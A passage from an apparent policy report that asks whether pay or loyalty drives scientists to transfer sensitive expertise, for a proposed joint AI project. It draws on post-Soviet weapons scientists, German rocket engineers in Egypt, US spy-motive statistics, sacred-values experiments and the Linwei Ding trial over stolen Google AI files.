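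Whether loyalty prevents a transfer also depends on what the scientist's government wants. Schweitzer thought few scientists still working at sensitive laboratories would respond to a foreign approach without official permission, but he also thought the security services might relax the rules if Moscow liked the price. A patriotic scientist who turned down a private offer could then do the same work for the same foreign government under an approved contract.

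Attachment to an institute may weaken after a scientist leaves it. Schweitzer mentions reports that Chinese organisations had recruited retired weapons specialists in the Urals, where he thought grandparents needed to help support their extended families. Family ties, which might otherwise keep someone at home, gave these people a reason to sell what they knew. Age seems to matter as well. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later study of the same 602 scientists, found that younger people were more likely to hold individualistic norms than socially oriented ones. This fits with younger scientists being more willing to consider leaving, and suggests that the next generation may not accept the conditions the last one did.

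### German rocket engineers in Egypt

In July 1962 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced successful tests of missiles that could reach anywhere in Israel. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, he had recruited German scientists who had developed the V-1 and V-2, the missiles Germany fired at Britain during the Second World War. West Germany had agreed in 1954 not to build long-range missiles, so Egypt could offer German rocket engineers work that was scarce at home.

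The engineers described their motives as innocent. Eugen Sänger, a rocket expert from Stuttgart, said in an interview covered by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientist Admits He Built High Space Rocket for Egypt* that the Egyptians had invited him in 1960 to build a rocket for weather research. Wolfgang Pilz, who led the German team, denied that his work was directed against Israel and compared it to West German foreign aid, according to the agency's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*. Both men had good reason to play down the military uses of their work. But neither professed devotion to Egypt's cause, which made them much easier to hire away than a believer like Fuchs.

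By late 1964 West Germany and other Western governments were quietly offering the German scientists in Egypt well-paid jobs elsewhere, according to unconfirmed reports in the agency's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay*. Two of about ten rocket scientists had left. Some 120 engineers and skilled workers, 60% of the staff at a factory making aircraft fuselages, had given notice for the end of the year. The agency also reported that Junkers, a German aircraft company, said it had already hired missile experts who didn't want to extend their Egyptian contracts. At least 80 more Germans went home over five months in 1965, and Pilz, the last of the senior missile scientists, refused to renew his contract and left secretly.

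Israel's intelligence service had been trying to drive the German engineers out of Egypt with letter bombs and threats. Early in 1963 the Swiss police arrested two men, one of them an Israeli, for threatening the daughter of Hans Goercke, a leading rocket expert, to make him come home. An engineer who took a job in Germany in 1964 may therefore have wanted safety as much as the salary. The agency reported that the Germans still in Cairo denied higher pay had lured their colleagues away, but having stayed, they had reason to deny that better offers were available.

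The order of events helps somewhat to separate money from fear. In October 1961, before the violence began, the West German government asked Sänger and his colleagues to return. Sänger did, but most of his colleagues stayed, so an official appeal alone was not enough. The wave of resignations came more than a year after the threat to Goercke's daughter and coincided with the job offers and the end of many contracts. The fuselage workers are the best evidence that pay mattered, because Israel's known targets were mostly the rocket specialists. Fear may also have kept some people in Egypt. Pilz said he did not plan to return to West Germany because he was concerned for his personal safety.

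The agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo* attributes the departures to three changes in 1965: low morale after a dispute between Cairo and Bonn over West German relations with Israel, Egypt's shortage of hard currency for salaries, and financial inducements from the German government and industry. Two of these concern money, which suggests pay mattered a good deal. Nobody can say how many would have left for higher salaries if there had been no bombs and Egypt had kept paying on time.

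Even successful offers had a limited effect for a while. The agency's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* states that more than 120 new Germans arrived from December 1964, more than had just left. On another occasion, about 60 aircraft technicians went to Egypt even though American officials and German aircraft firms tried to stop them. When an engineer is hired away, a government that can still pay will look for a replacement. Egypt found the leaders harder to replace, and after Pilz left, no German held a senior post in the missile programme.

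### When pay is likely to work

Pay works best at preventing expertise transfer when people would leave because of hardship or a lack of suitable work, and have no strong commitment to the country making the rival offer. The Russian scientists and German engineers fit these conditions much better than Fuchs did. In both cases the successful offers also included work that allowed physicists to stay in physics and aircraft engineers to keep building aircraft at home.

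Payments have to continue for as long as the hardship does. Western governments offered Russian scientists one- and two-year projects, reasoning that busy people would not have time to look for other buyers. Critics called this unsustainable bribery. Schweitzer concedes that they correctly predicted that many projects would end when the first grants ran out, because neither the Russian government nor private companies took over the funding.

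Grants reduce the number of people a foreign recruiter can tempt, but they don't guarantee that secrets stay safe. Schweitzer estimated that 60,000 former Soviet specialists had skills that a state seeking such weapons might want. If Ball and Gerber's percentages applied to all of them, which is a large assumption, giving everyone a Western grant would reduce the number willing to consider leaving from 15,000 to about 7,000. That would make recruitment harder, but a foreign programme might need only a few dozen specialists. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly said that the Moscow centre could not prevent determined espionage and that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's'" could do damage.

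Leading AI researchers are generally very well paid, so few are in the position of an unpaid physicist in Snezhinsk. The comparison is closer for a researcher who has lost her job, or whose visa or clearance keeps her from doing the work she trained for. A joint project could help her at modest cost, and a secure post would probably help her more than a bonus.

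## How often loyalty outweighs money among convicted American spies

Fuchs, Hall and Khan are famous partly because they were unusual, so their cases can't show how common their motives are. The fullest public figures come from a database of American spies that PERSEREC, the Defense Department research centre behind Herbig's study, has kept since the 1980s. Of the 209 people in Herbig's 2017 edition, 102 spied mainly for money and 52 mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause. Among the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, money was the main motive for 25 and loyalty for 24.

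### Who counts as a spy

Most of the 209 people in the database were convicted, but a conviction isn't required. The database also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, as long as there is clear evidence that they spied or tried to. People charged as unregistered agents of a foreign government are included if they collected information for it. The previous edition, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), counts Katrina Leung, an FBI source who secretly took information from her FBI handler for China, even though a judge dismissed the case against her.

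The database covers only US citizens, so the 209 people in it don't include Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese national who went to prison for 18 months. She was a courier in the operation that bought documents from Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst filmed taking cash.

### How coders ranked the motives

Several coders worked on the database over the years, using a shared codebook and mostly published sources such as press reports and biographies. They recorded every motive they found for each person and ranked them where the evidence allowed. Herbig calls a motive "strong" if it was the person's only motive or ranked first, so everyone has exactly one strong motive. The ranking is subjective, since the coders did not interview the spies.

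Money leads loyalty by only one person after 1990, so ranking loyalty above money in a single case like Tai Shen Kuo's would put loyalty ahead. Kuo, the businessman who paid Bergersen, was born in Taiwan, became an American citizen and spied for China. Herbig puts money first among his motives, loyalty to China second and thrills third, so he counts as a money case. Robert Kim, a civilian computer specialist in US naval intelligence, passed classified documents to South Korea. The 2008 edition presents him as an example of divided loyalties, although he and his brother also planned to copy a military computer system and sell it to the South Korean government.

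Herbig's description of a case can also change between editions. Frederick Hamilton, a US defence intelligence technician in Peru, gave Ecuador secret reports on Peru's military because he thought this would prevent a war. The 2008 edition uses him to illustrate divided loyalties, while the 2017 edition lists him among people who spied to ingratiate themselves with someone. He may have had both motives, but the strong-motive figures can include only one.

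### Main motives since 1947

The table groups people by when they began spying, which may be decades before anyone caught them. Herbig adds up rounded figures, so a few percentages are slightly low.

| Strong motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
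| Disgruntlement | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 (1%) | 2 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

Money peaked as a motive in the 1980s largely because many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, usually without success. One of them, Airman Edward Buchanan, wrote to the Soviet and East German embassies before he had access to anything secret. He then sold data from an electronics magazine for $1,000 to American agents posing as Soviets. An earlier edition, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), found that among people with a single motive, three-quarters of those in the military said they had spied for money, but only a quarter of the civilians. Most spies since 1990 have been civilians, which probably explains part of the decline in money as a motive.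 AI researchers are mostly civilians, so they may also be less motivated by money than the overall figures suggest.

Herbig offers three reasons for the rise in divided loyalties. Cheaper travel and better communications make it easier to maintain ties abroad, more people with such ties hold sensitive jobs, and the database now covers more kinds of offence. The collapse of the Soviet Union may also have contributed, because it removed the main buyer. The Soviet Union and its allies were the recipients in 83% of the attempts by people who began spying before 1980, but only 13% of those by people who began after 1990.

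Money was a main or secondary motive for 37 of the 67 most recent spies (55%), and loyalty for 30. The 2017 edition's summary gives 28% for money, but that is its share of all the motives recorded, not of the people. When present, loyalty was somewhat more likely than money to be the main motive (24 of 30 people, compared with 25 of 37). The wish for recognition, so important to Khan, was a motive for 18 people but the main one for only one of them.

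### Why so many spies received nothing

Among the 172 spies whose payment is known, the share who were paid nothing rose from 35% in the earliest group to 60% in the 1980s and 68% after 1990. This rise does not show that spies were losing interest in money, because the 1980s had the highest share of people spying for money, and most of them still received nothing. The authorities caught 39% of that decade's spies before they could pass on any information, compared with 9% of those who began earlier.

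Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence analyst, is a later example. He drafted letters offering satellite intelligence to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi for $13 million, and complained in them about his small pension. The FBI arrested him in August 2001 as he boarded a flight to Switzerland. He cared about money, even though he was never paid.

Of the people whose payment is known, 24, or about one in seven, were unpaid spies who acted from conviction and sought no money. The number who didn't want money may be higher, because some of those caught before they could deliver anything might have refused payment.

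Including spies who were caught early also makes money look more important than it was among those who passed information. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, the first edition in the series, found that people stopped at their first attempt were more likely to be motivated by money alone. Those who succeeded in passing information were generally better educated, more likely to be civilians and less likely to be motivated by money.

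### Why the 2008 edition put loyalty first

The Associated Press (2008) reported that American spies were increasingly acting from ideology instead of for money. Of the 37 people then known to have begun spying since 1990, 17 had acted solely or mainly from loyalty to another country or cause, and 10 for money. Before 1990, money had led loyalty by 77 to 22. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, also reported that financial incentives were playing a diminishing role.

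The press reported the numbers correctly, but the edition's own summary overstated the change. It says that 57% of Americans who spied since 1990 were motivated solely by divided loyalties. In Herbig's table, the 57% is 8 of the 14 people who had only one motive. Those 8 were 22% of all 37 spies in that period.

By 2017 the post-1990 group had grown by 30 people. The number motivated mainly by money had risen by 15 and the number motivated mainly by loyalty by 7, which put money narrowly ahead. Some of this change may come from coders reclassifying older cases, but most of it probably comes from the new ones.

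The written rules for inclusion were the same in both editions, but the mix of cases changed as prosecutors brought more charges for leaks, export violations and acting as a foreign agent. Classic espionage, in which someone passes protected national security information to a foreign government, made up about 95% of cases before 1990 and 78% afterwards. In one of the newer kinds of case, John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor, received four years in prison for letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on restricted research for Air Force drones.

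Herbig thinks the wider range of offences helped raise the share of divided loyalties. That would not explain why money caught up, but export cases, which often involve selling restricted goods, may have raised the share motivated by money. The motive tables don't separate the types of offence, so they can't show how the wider range affected either share.

Between the two editions, the database gained six people who had begun spying before 1990. Loyalty cases from those years also rose by six, from 22 to 28, while the totals for every other motive stayed the same. Six cases are too few to prove much, and recoding could have produced the same totals. But if spies who act from loyalty tend to come to light later, the post-1990 figures still understate how many there are.

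Money and loyalty are therefore too close to rank as main motives since 1990. But both editions show that loyalty was a much more common main motive after 1990 than in the 1980s, when it accounted for fewer than a fifth of cases.

### Who is missing

The database begins in 1947, after the atomic spies had done their wartime work. Herbig and Wiskoff explain that the centre keeps earlier cases in a separate database, and they estimate that several hundred Americans spied for the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Many of them were presumably communists, so including them would probably raise the share of spies motivated by loyalty considerably. Fuchs and Khan would be missing in any case because they were not American citizens.

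Uncaught spies are missing too, as are those whose cases remain classified. Government policy partly determines which cases become public. Wood and Wiskoff suggest that the Carter administration's 1977 decision to prosecute spies more aggressively may explain some of the later increase in cases. Chance also affects which spies are found. The United States captured Iraqi intelligence files during the Iraq War, and Herbig says these files contributed to the growth in foreign-agent cases. Equally loyal agents of a country whose files stayed secret would have been harder to find.

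The figures for divided loyalties also count people loyal to another country together with communists and supporters of al-Qaeda. The 2008 edition makes it possible to separate out the communists. Of the people with an allegiance to another country or cause, 9 of the 14 who began spying before 1980 were committed to communism, compared with 5 of the 17 who began after 1990. The later five spied for Cuba or North Korea. The other 12 recent cases still mix national loyalty with other causes.

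For an AI project, the most serious gap may be that only one of the 209 cases involved economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Almost all the others involved government secrets or restricted military technology. The data also end in 2015, so they provide little direct evidence about people who work for private AI companies.

### Why a common motive does not make a group suspect

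The database covers only spies, so Herbig's figures show how many spies had foreign ties. They don't give the rate at which people with such ties become spies, which is what an employer needs to know. The rise in divided loyalties therefore doesn't show that people with foreign ties are likely to spy.

Herbig and Wiskoff found that naturalised citizens made up 17% of the spies in their study but only 3.8% of the US population. This suggests that naturalised citizens are more likely to spy, but it compares spies with the whole country instead of with people who had access to secrets. Foreign intelligence services also approach immigrants more often, which may explain some of the difference. They had recruited 46% of the naturalised spies, against 17% of the native-born ones.

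The risk that any one person with foreign ties will spy can still be small, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a million people have access to secrets, 100,000 of them have close ties abroad, and 20 of the million spy over some period. Ten of the spies act from loyalty to another country, and all ten have close foreign ties. The other ten have no such ties. Loyalty then accounts for half of all spying, and people with close foreign ties are nine times as likely to spy as everyone else, but only one in 10,000 of them does.

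Even a very good test would not change this much. If it caught nine of the ten spies with foreign ties and wrongly flagged just 1% of the loyal employees in that group, about 1,000 people, more than 99% of those flagged would be innocent.

The real rate at a joint AI project could be much higher, because a rival would try hard to recruit its staff. If it were 100 times higher than in the illustration, a project with 500 such employees would have about five spies. That would be a serious threat and a good reason to limit what any one person can copy. But the other 495 or so would be loyal, and the project would lose their work if it excluded them or if open suspicion drove them away.

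Screening people by birthplace would also miss many of the spies it was meant to stop. Herbig found that 13 of the 30 people since 1990 whose motives included divided loyalties were born in the United States.

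## Experiments in which an offer of money hardened refusal

Herbig's figures show how often spies acted from loyalty, but not how loyal people react to an offer of money. Psychologists and economists have tested this by asking people about a deal with and without a payment. In several of these experiments, the payment increased opposition to the deal. If scientists reacted the same way, an inclusion payment could make them more determined to refuse.

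### Iran's nuclear programme

The experiment closest to the case of a joint AI project concerns Iran's nuclear programme, a national technology programme that rival states wanted stopped. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online in Farsi. They recruited people through email lists and website advertisements, which produced a young, well-educated and mostly male sample. Over 40% lived outside Iran.

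The researchers looked for people who held the programme as a sacred value, one that a person refuses to trade for money or other material goods. They asked 1,418 of the participants how they felt about Iran ending its development of nuclear energy. Participants could answer that this definitely needed to happen, that they did not object, that it was acceptable only if the benefits were great enough, or that it shouldn't happen however great the benefits were. The researchers counted the 193 people (14%) who chose the last answer as holding a sacred value.

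Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical deal. In the basic version, Iran would give up its nuclear energy programme and surrender its facilities to the United Nations, and Israel would do the same. The second version added $40 billion in economic funds for Iran, and the third threatened additional sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they approved of the deal and how angry they thought Iranians would be if their government accepted it.

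Among people with the sacred value, those who read a version with money or sanctions approved of the deal less than those who read the basic version, and they predicted more anger. This held even after the researchers allowed for how misleading people thought the deal was, so suspicion doesn't seem to explain it. The other 86% gave much the same answers whichever version they read, so the offer of $40 billion apparently didn't raise their approval either.

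The evidence for this backfire is fairly thin. Reactions to the money and the sanctions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined the two groups and gave no separate result for money. For the combined group, the fall in approval has a p-value of 0.041 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The result for anger is stronger (p = 0.013), but it measures people's guesses about how other Iranians would feel.

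Dehghani and colleagues asked the remaining 579 participants the same questions about nuclear weapons. A similar share, 13%, held the weapons programme sacred, but adding money or sanctions did not significantly change their approval. The researchers suggest that nuclear energy was more closely tied to sovereignty, and participants did rate it higher than weapons as a source of respect, a religious duty and a national value. But only 75 people held the weapons programme sacred, so the survey could easily have missed an effect. A direct comparison of the two surveys found no significant difference in how the added terms changed approval, so it is unclear whether the backfire was specific to energy.

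A group of 14% can still matter if it is close to power. Sacred values were more common among participants living in Iran than among those abroad, and among supporters of the Islamic Republic's flag. The researchers point out that Iran expanded its nuclear work as sanctions increased, though it might have done so anyway. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief, but it kept the programme itself, which the 14% had refused to trade.

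### Israelis and Palestinians

An earlier experiment provides stronger evidence. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All opposed compromise on the issues in question, but only some said that no benefit to their people could ever justify it. This group, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees, far more than the share of Iranians who held nuclear energy sacred.

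Participants read about peace deals that required a painful concession. In one deal, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. Some settlers read a version in which the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In another deal, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Some students read a version in which Israel would also pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years.

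The extra benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition to the deal. It had the opposite effect on people who opposed compromise but didn't treat the issue as sacred. An average across everyone could hide this split, so a payment might raise overall support for a project while antagonising the people of most concern. Some versions replaced cash with another material benefit, a life of peace and prosperity, and these also hardened the absolutists.

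A third of the participants read a version in which the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. For example, Israel would formally give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank, or Palestinians would give up any claim to their right of return. Among absolutist students, these concessions roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by three-quarters. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would be carried out successfully, which suggests that they weren't simply reacting to a better bargain.

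People can be less angry about a deal and still reject it. In *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), Atran and Axelrod describe putting similar trade-offs to political leaders in 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a deal that included substantial American aid: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He thought an apology was important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was open to a deal if all the main Palestinian factions recognised a Jewish state, but he also wanted new Palestinian textbooks and a border that would keep Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. For both men, a symbolic concession could open negotiations but not replace land or security.

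A public apology can also make money acceptable. In the early 1950s Israel badly needed funds, but according to Atran and Axelrod it would not consider any sum from West Germany until the Germans publicly declared contrition for the murder of European Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's statement to parliament in September 1951 was half-hearted, but it was enough to start a reconciliation, and West Germany went on to pay reparations.

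### A nuclear waste site in Switzerland

Payment can also weaken existing willingness, an effect economists call crowding out. In the best-known example, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. According to a summary in Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of 305 residents were willing when compensation wasn't mentioned, but 24.6% were when it was offered. Among 206 residents in another survey, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The offers went up to $8,700 a person, and the amount made no difference to acceptance.

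Unlike the absolutists in the West Bank, about half of these people had been ready to accept the site without payment. That may make the Swiss result more worrying for a joint project, because most of its staff would presumably keep its secrets out of ordinary professional duty. A bonus for loyalty might lead some of them to think of loyalty as something they sell.

The Swiss respondents' answers were not binding, however. Migenda and Nold's *The Swiss Concept* reports that when the canton of Nidwalden held a real referendum on the repository in June 1995, 52% voted against it, although the host community, Wolfenschiessen, was in favour. Neither result isolates the effect of compensation, but the community's support shows that predicting a real decision from the 24.6% would be risky.

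### Why an offer might backfire

The simplest explanation is that people take the offer as an insult, as Atran and Axelrod think the absolutists did. The size of a payment can also change its meaning. Atran and Axelrod asked relatives and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation society should give a bomber's family. Ten thousand dinars was more acceptable than a hundred thousand, and a million was much less acceptable still. A small sum helped a family that had lost a wage earner and perhaps its house, while a large one implied that the bomber had died for money. Fuchs could likewise take £100 from the Soviet Union without thinking of himself as a hired man.

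Another explanation is that payment replaces a moral reason for acting. In 1970 the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. Economists such as Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, who discussed his claim over the next two years, assumed instead that payment would add to people's existing altruism. The economist Bolle mentions a later field experiment in Israeli kindergartens, where parents who often collected their children late came even later once they had to pay a fine. Presumably they had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting and now felt they were buying a service.

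Payment can also spoil the impression a good deed makes on others, which *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (2021) discusses as reputational motivation. A donor who takes money can no longer be sure her neighbours will think her generous.

Finally, people may refuse money because they suspect a hidden cost. In an experiment described in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, researchers offered strangers a cookie, and 39.4% ate it. Among strangers who were also offered $2 to eat it, 20.5% did. Residents near a proposed waste site could similarly infer from generous compensation that the site was dangerous. But Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) cite a review that found that explanations of this kind fit only about a third of the economic experiments it covered. Much of the rest seemed to depend on framing,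 meaning that the incentive changed what kind of decision people thought they were making.

It matters which explanation is right. A frank account of the job might reassure an AI researcher who wonders why a project is paying so much, but explaining the terms more fully could further offend one who thinks the project is trying to buy her loyalty to her country.

### How well the results hold up

The Iranian finding began with a very small study, *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), which reported that some Iranians treated the nuclear programme as sacred and reacted badly to material incentives. The science journalist Sharon Begley, in *when nukes become sacred*, gives the sample as 72 people, of whom 11% (about eight) refused to give up the programme whatever the benefits. The 2010 survey was much larger and found a similar pattern for nuclear energy but not for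 nuclear weapons. Atran, Ginges and Medin worked on the Iranian surveys and the Israeli–Palestinian one, so these studies are less independent than if three separate teams had run them.

Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that an offer of annual compensation did not significantly reduce opposition to a repository at Yucca Mountain, but did not harden it either. Opposition depended instead on the risk people saw to future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. The researchers recommended measures such as strict federal standards and local control over the repository's operation.

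The Lakota Sioux, many of them very poor, have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which they regard as part of their identity as a people. This is Atran and Axelrod's best counterexample to critics who doubt that any value is truly sacred. The critics think people who refuse a trade are posturing or holding out for a better offer, and would give in if the price were high enough. Atran and Axelrod also object that this view predicts nothing, because it can explain any refusal after the event. The Lakota case shows that people may refuse even an offer large enough to transform their lives, though it doesn't prove that no sum would ever be enough.

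Researchers have also tested the objection with smaller real sums. In *The price of your soul*, participants could ask for between $1 and $100 to sign away one of their values, or refuse to sell it. They sold some values and kept others, and the most common responses were to ask for $1 or to refuse. People therefore seem to treat some of their values as not for sale. But signing the document committed them to nothing, and how people respond to $100 is a poor guide to what they would do for a career's worth of salary.

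Newer work on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict makes material benefits look more promising than the 2007 experiments did. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* found that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals brought tangible improvements to daily life, such as freedom of movement and the release of prisoners, but they also included recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These results describe each population as a whole, so a minority could still reject every such deal. *What Sustains Wars*, which comes from the sacred-values research tradition, also accepts that practical calculation plays a large part in conflicts, although it warns that buying off committed adversaries "could well backfire".

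A payment can therefore backfire, but it can also help or make no difference. The best evidence of backfire concerns people who have already said that no benefit would change their minds.

### From survey answers to a scientist's career

The sacred-value surveys asked members of the public to judge a deal between governments. The $40 billion was hypothetical and none of it would have gone to participants directly, so they gave up nothing by rejecting it. A scientist considering a job has to think about rent, colleagues and where his children will go to school. The surveys also measured approval and anger, not espionage. A researcher who felt insulted by an offer might just turn it down, and these experiments don't show that he would then be more likely to pass on secrets.

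An ordinary salary is unlikely to cause much offence, because people expect to be paid for work. The Russian scientists whom Ball and Gerber surveyed tended to be patriotic, yet many had taken Western grants, which did not require them to renounce their country. Software developers are a closer comparison to AI researchers, and many contribute to free, open-source programs because they enjoy it. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) cites a study in which pay did not undermine the motivation of developers working on Apache, a major open-source project. It also summarises the theory that rewards weaken motivation when people find them controlling and strengthen it when people find them supportive. On that theory, a secure salary is less likely to weaken motivation than a bonus that depends on repeated proof of loyalty.

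Cash in return for a promise never to help one's own country is much closer to the deals that made absolutists angry, and so is an agreement between governments in which a rival limits its AI programme in exchange for money. Forethought's proposal partly resembles such an agreement, since countries must stay below a training limit to receive their share of the profits. None of these experiments covered AI, so they don't show how many people in a rival country would regard a national AI programme as sacred. But some Iranians already regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred when it was still fairly recent, so this kind of attachment doesn't need centuries of history.

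A share in governance might be more acceptable than cash, especially if the project presented it as a right rather than a reward for giving something up. Kunreuther's recommendation of local control and the effect of symbolic concessions both suggest this, but neither study tested an offer of shared control. In the Israeli–Palestinian experiments, the concession that reduced anger also required the other side to give up something it held sacred. A seat on an advisory board would require the leading state to give up very little, and a rival might see it as another attempt to buy consent. Real power over the project would be a more serious concession, but it would also be a material benefit, so these experiments don't show how a committed nationalist would react to it.

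## Linwei Ding: a court asks whether stolen AI secrets were meant for a state

In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while he pursued a better career in China. A jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge overturned the espionage verdict in August. Ding had real offers to consider, unlike the Iranians, Israelis and Palestinians in the sacred-value surveys, who judged hypothetical deals. His trial revealed private messages about his offers.

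### A job search in China

The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, published a detailed account of the trial. Ding moved from China to California in 2010, took a master's degree, worked at two chip-design firms and joined Google in 2019. By 2020 he had a new baby and was close to becoming a permanent resident. That August he began messaging a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies there, mostly without success. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, thought he had too little experience developing GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. Another employer worried that people used to Google's in-house infrastructure would struggle elsewhere.

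One contact did lead to a job. In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and stock, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He accepted without telling Google.

Ding had started uploading Google's files to a personal account on 21 May. The files described the company's own AI chips, the machines built around those chips or GPUs, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a custom network card. He pasted text and screenshots into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. A Google security specialist testified that the pasting removed details the company's monitoring software relied on. By spring 2023 he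 had taken 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said the documents contained 105 trade secrets.

In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to brief Rongshu's staff on Google's internal document library. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back in China, and that the documents were confidential but knowledge was not once a person had left the job. This is roughly the distinction between documents and tacit knowledge, and Ding was taking both.

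The documents may have been less useful than their volume suggests. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone. An expert witness thought it "very implausible" that anybody could rebuild even part of Google's system from them. He was testifying for Ding, but an investor who considered backing the new business also complained that it hadn't explained the implementation in enough depth.

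### From private investors to state-owned customers

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Yuan and Ding planned a new venture called Zhisuan, which would sell software for training large AI models on thousands of chips. They met three leading investment firms in April 2023, but none invested. Ding left Rongshu that month and continued Zhisuan as his own company. That summer he won a place at MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator. Prosecutors said he had invented an email address for a Google vice-president and used it to give himself a reference.

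Ding began approaching the Chinese state that autumn. He reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had said it would co-invest 10 million yuan, and would provide computing power and project support if the head of MiraclePlus took part in Ding's company in some form. His slides for investors cited national policies on AI, and his list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank. When he pitched Zhisuan in Beijing in November, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system.

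Around the start of December, Ding applied to a talent plan run by a district of Shanghai. Chinese governments use these plans to attract researchers from abroad with salaries, research funds or laboratory space. In the Justice Department's translation, Ding wrote that his product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

Google noticed a smaller set of uploads in December. Ding told an investigator that he had no plans to leave and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Later that month he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, downloaded the stolen files to his own computer and resigned. Someone then told Google about his pitch. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

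### What the two offences require

Prosecutors divided the trade secrets into seven categories and charged Ding twice for each. To prove theft of trade secrets, they had to show that he meant to use the secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than Google, and that he knew or intended that this would harm Google. The beneficiary could be Ding himself or a private company. Each theft count carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

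Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, its agent or one of its "instrumentalities", such as a company it controls. Ding argued in 2025 that the charge could not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the law does not require any contact with a government. Someone who acts alone can therefore be guilty if he believes his theft will benefit a foreign state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* overstates what prosecutors had to prove when it faults them for not showing that Ding was "working for China".

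Neither offence depends on loyalty. A man who cares only about money commits economic espionage if he steals secrets to sell to a foreign ministry, because it is enough that he knows a foreign government will benefit. The charge may not apply to a patriot who steals them for a private start-up, if he doesn't expect his government to gain. The court's decision is therefore only indirect evidence of why Ding acted, and the facts that came out at trial are more informative.

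### The trial

Chhabria had doubts early on. At a hearing in April 2025, after the government's largely unsuccessful prosecutions of Chinese-born academics, he said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought this case if it had involved another country. Two months later he let the espionage charges go ahead, but called it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China "as opposed to benefiting himself", according to Law360's case timeline, *USA v. Ding*.

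The prosecution argued that Ding acted partly for himself. Prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury that wanting to help China succeed is no crime, but that Ding had wanted more from his career and "stole and lied to make himself rich", to make his company succeed and to help government-controlled organisations meet their AI goals. The evidence of benefit to the state included the talent-plan application and Ding's plans to help two state-controlled bodies with an AI supercomputer and custom chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The defence replied that Ding had kept notes for his own use and started a business, and that the two were unconnected.

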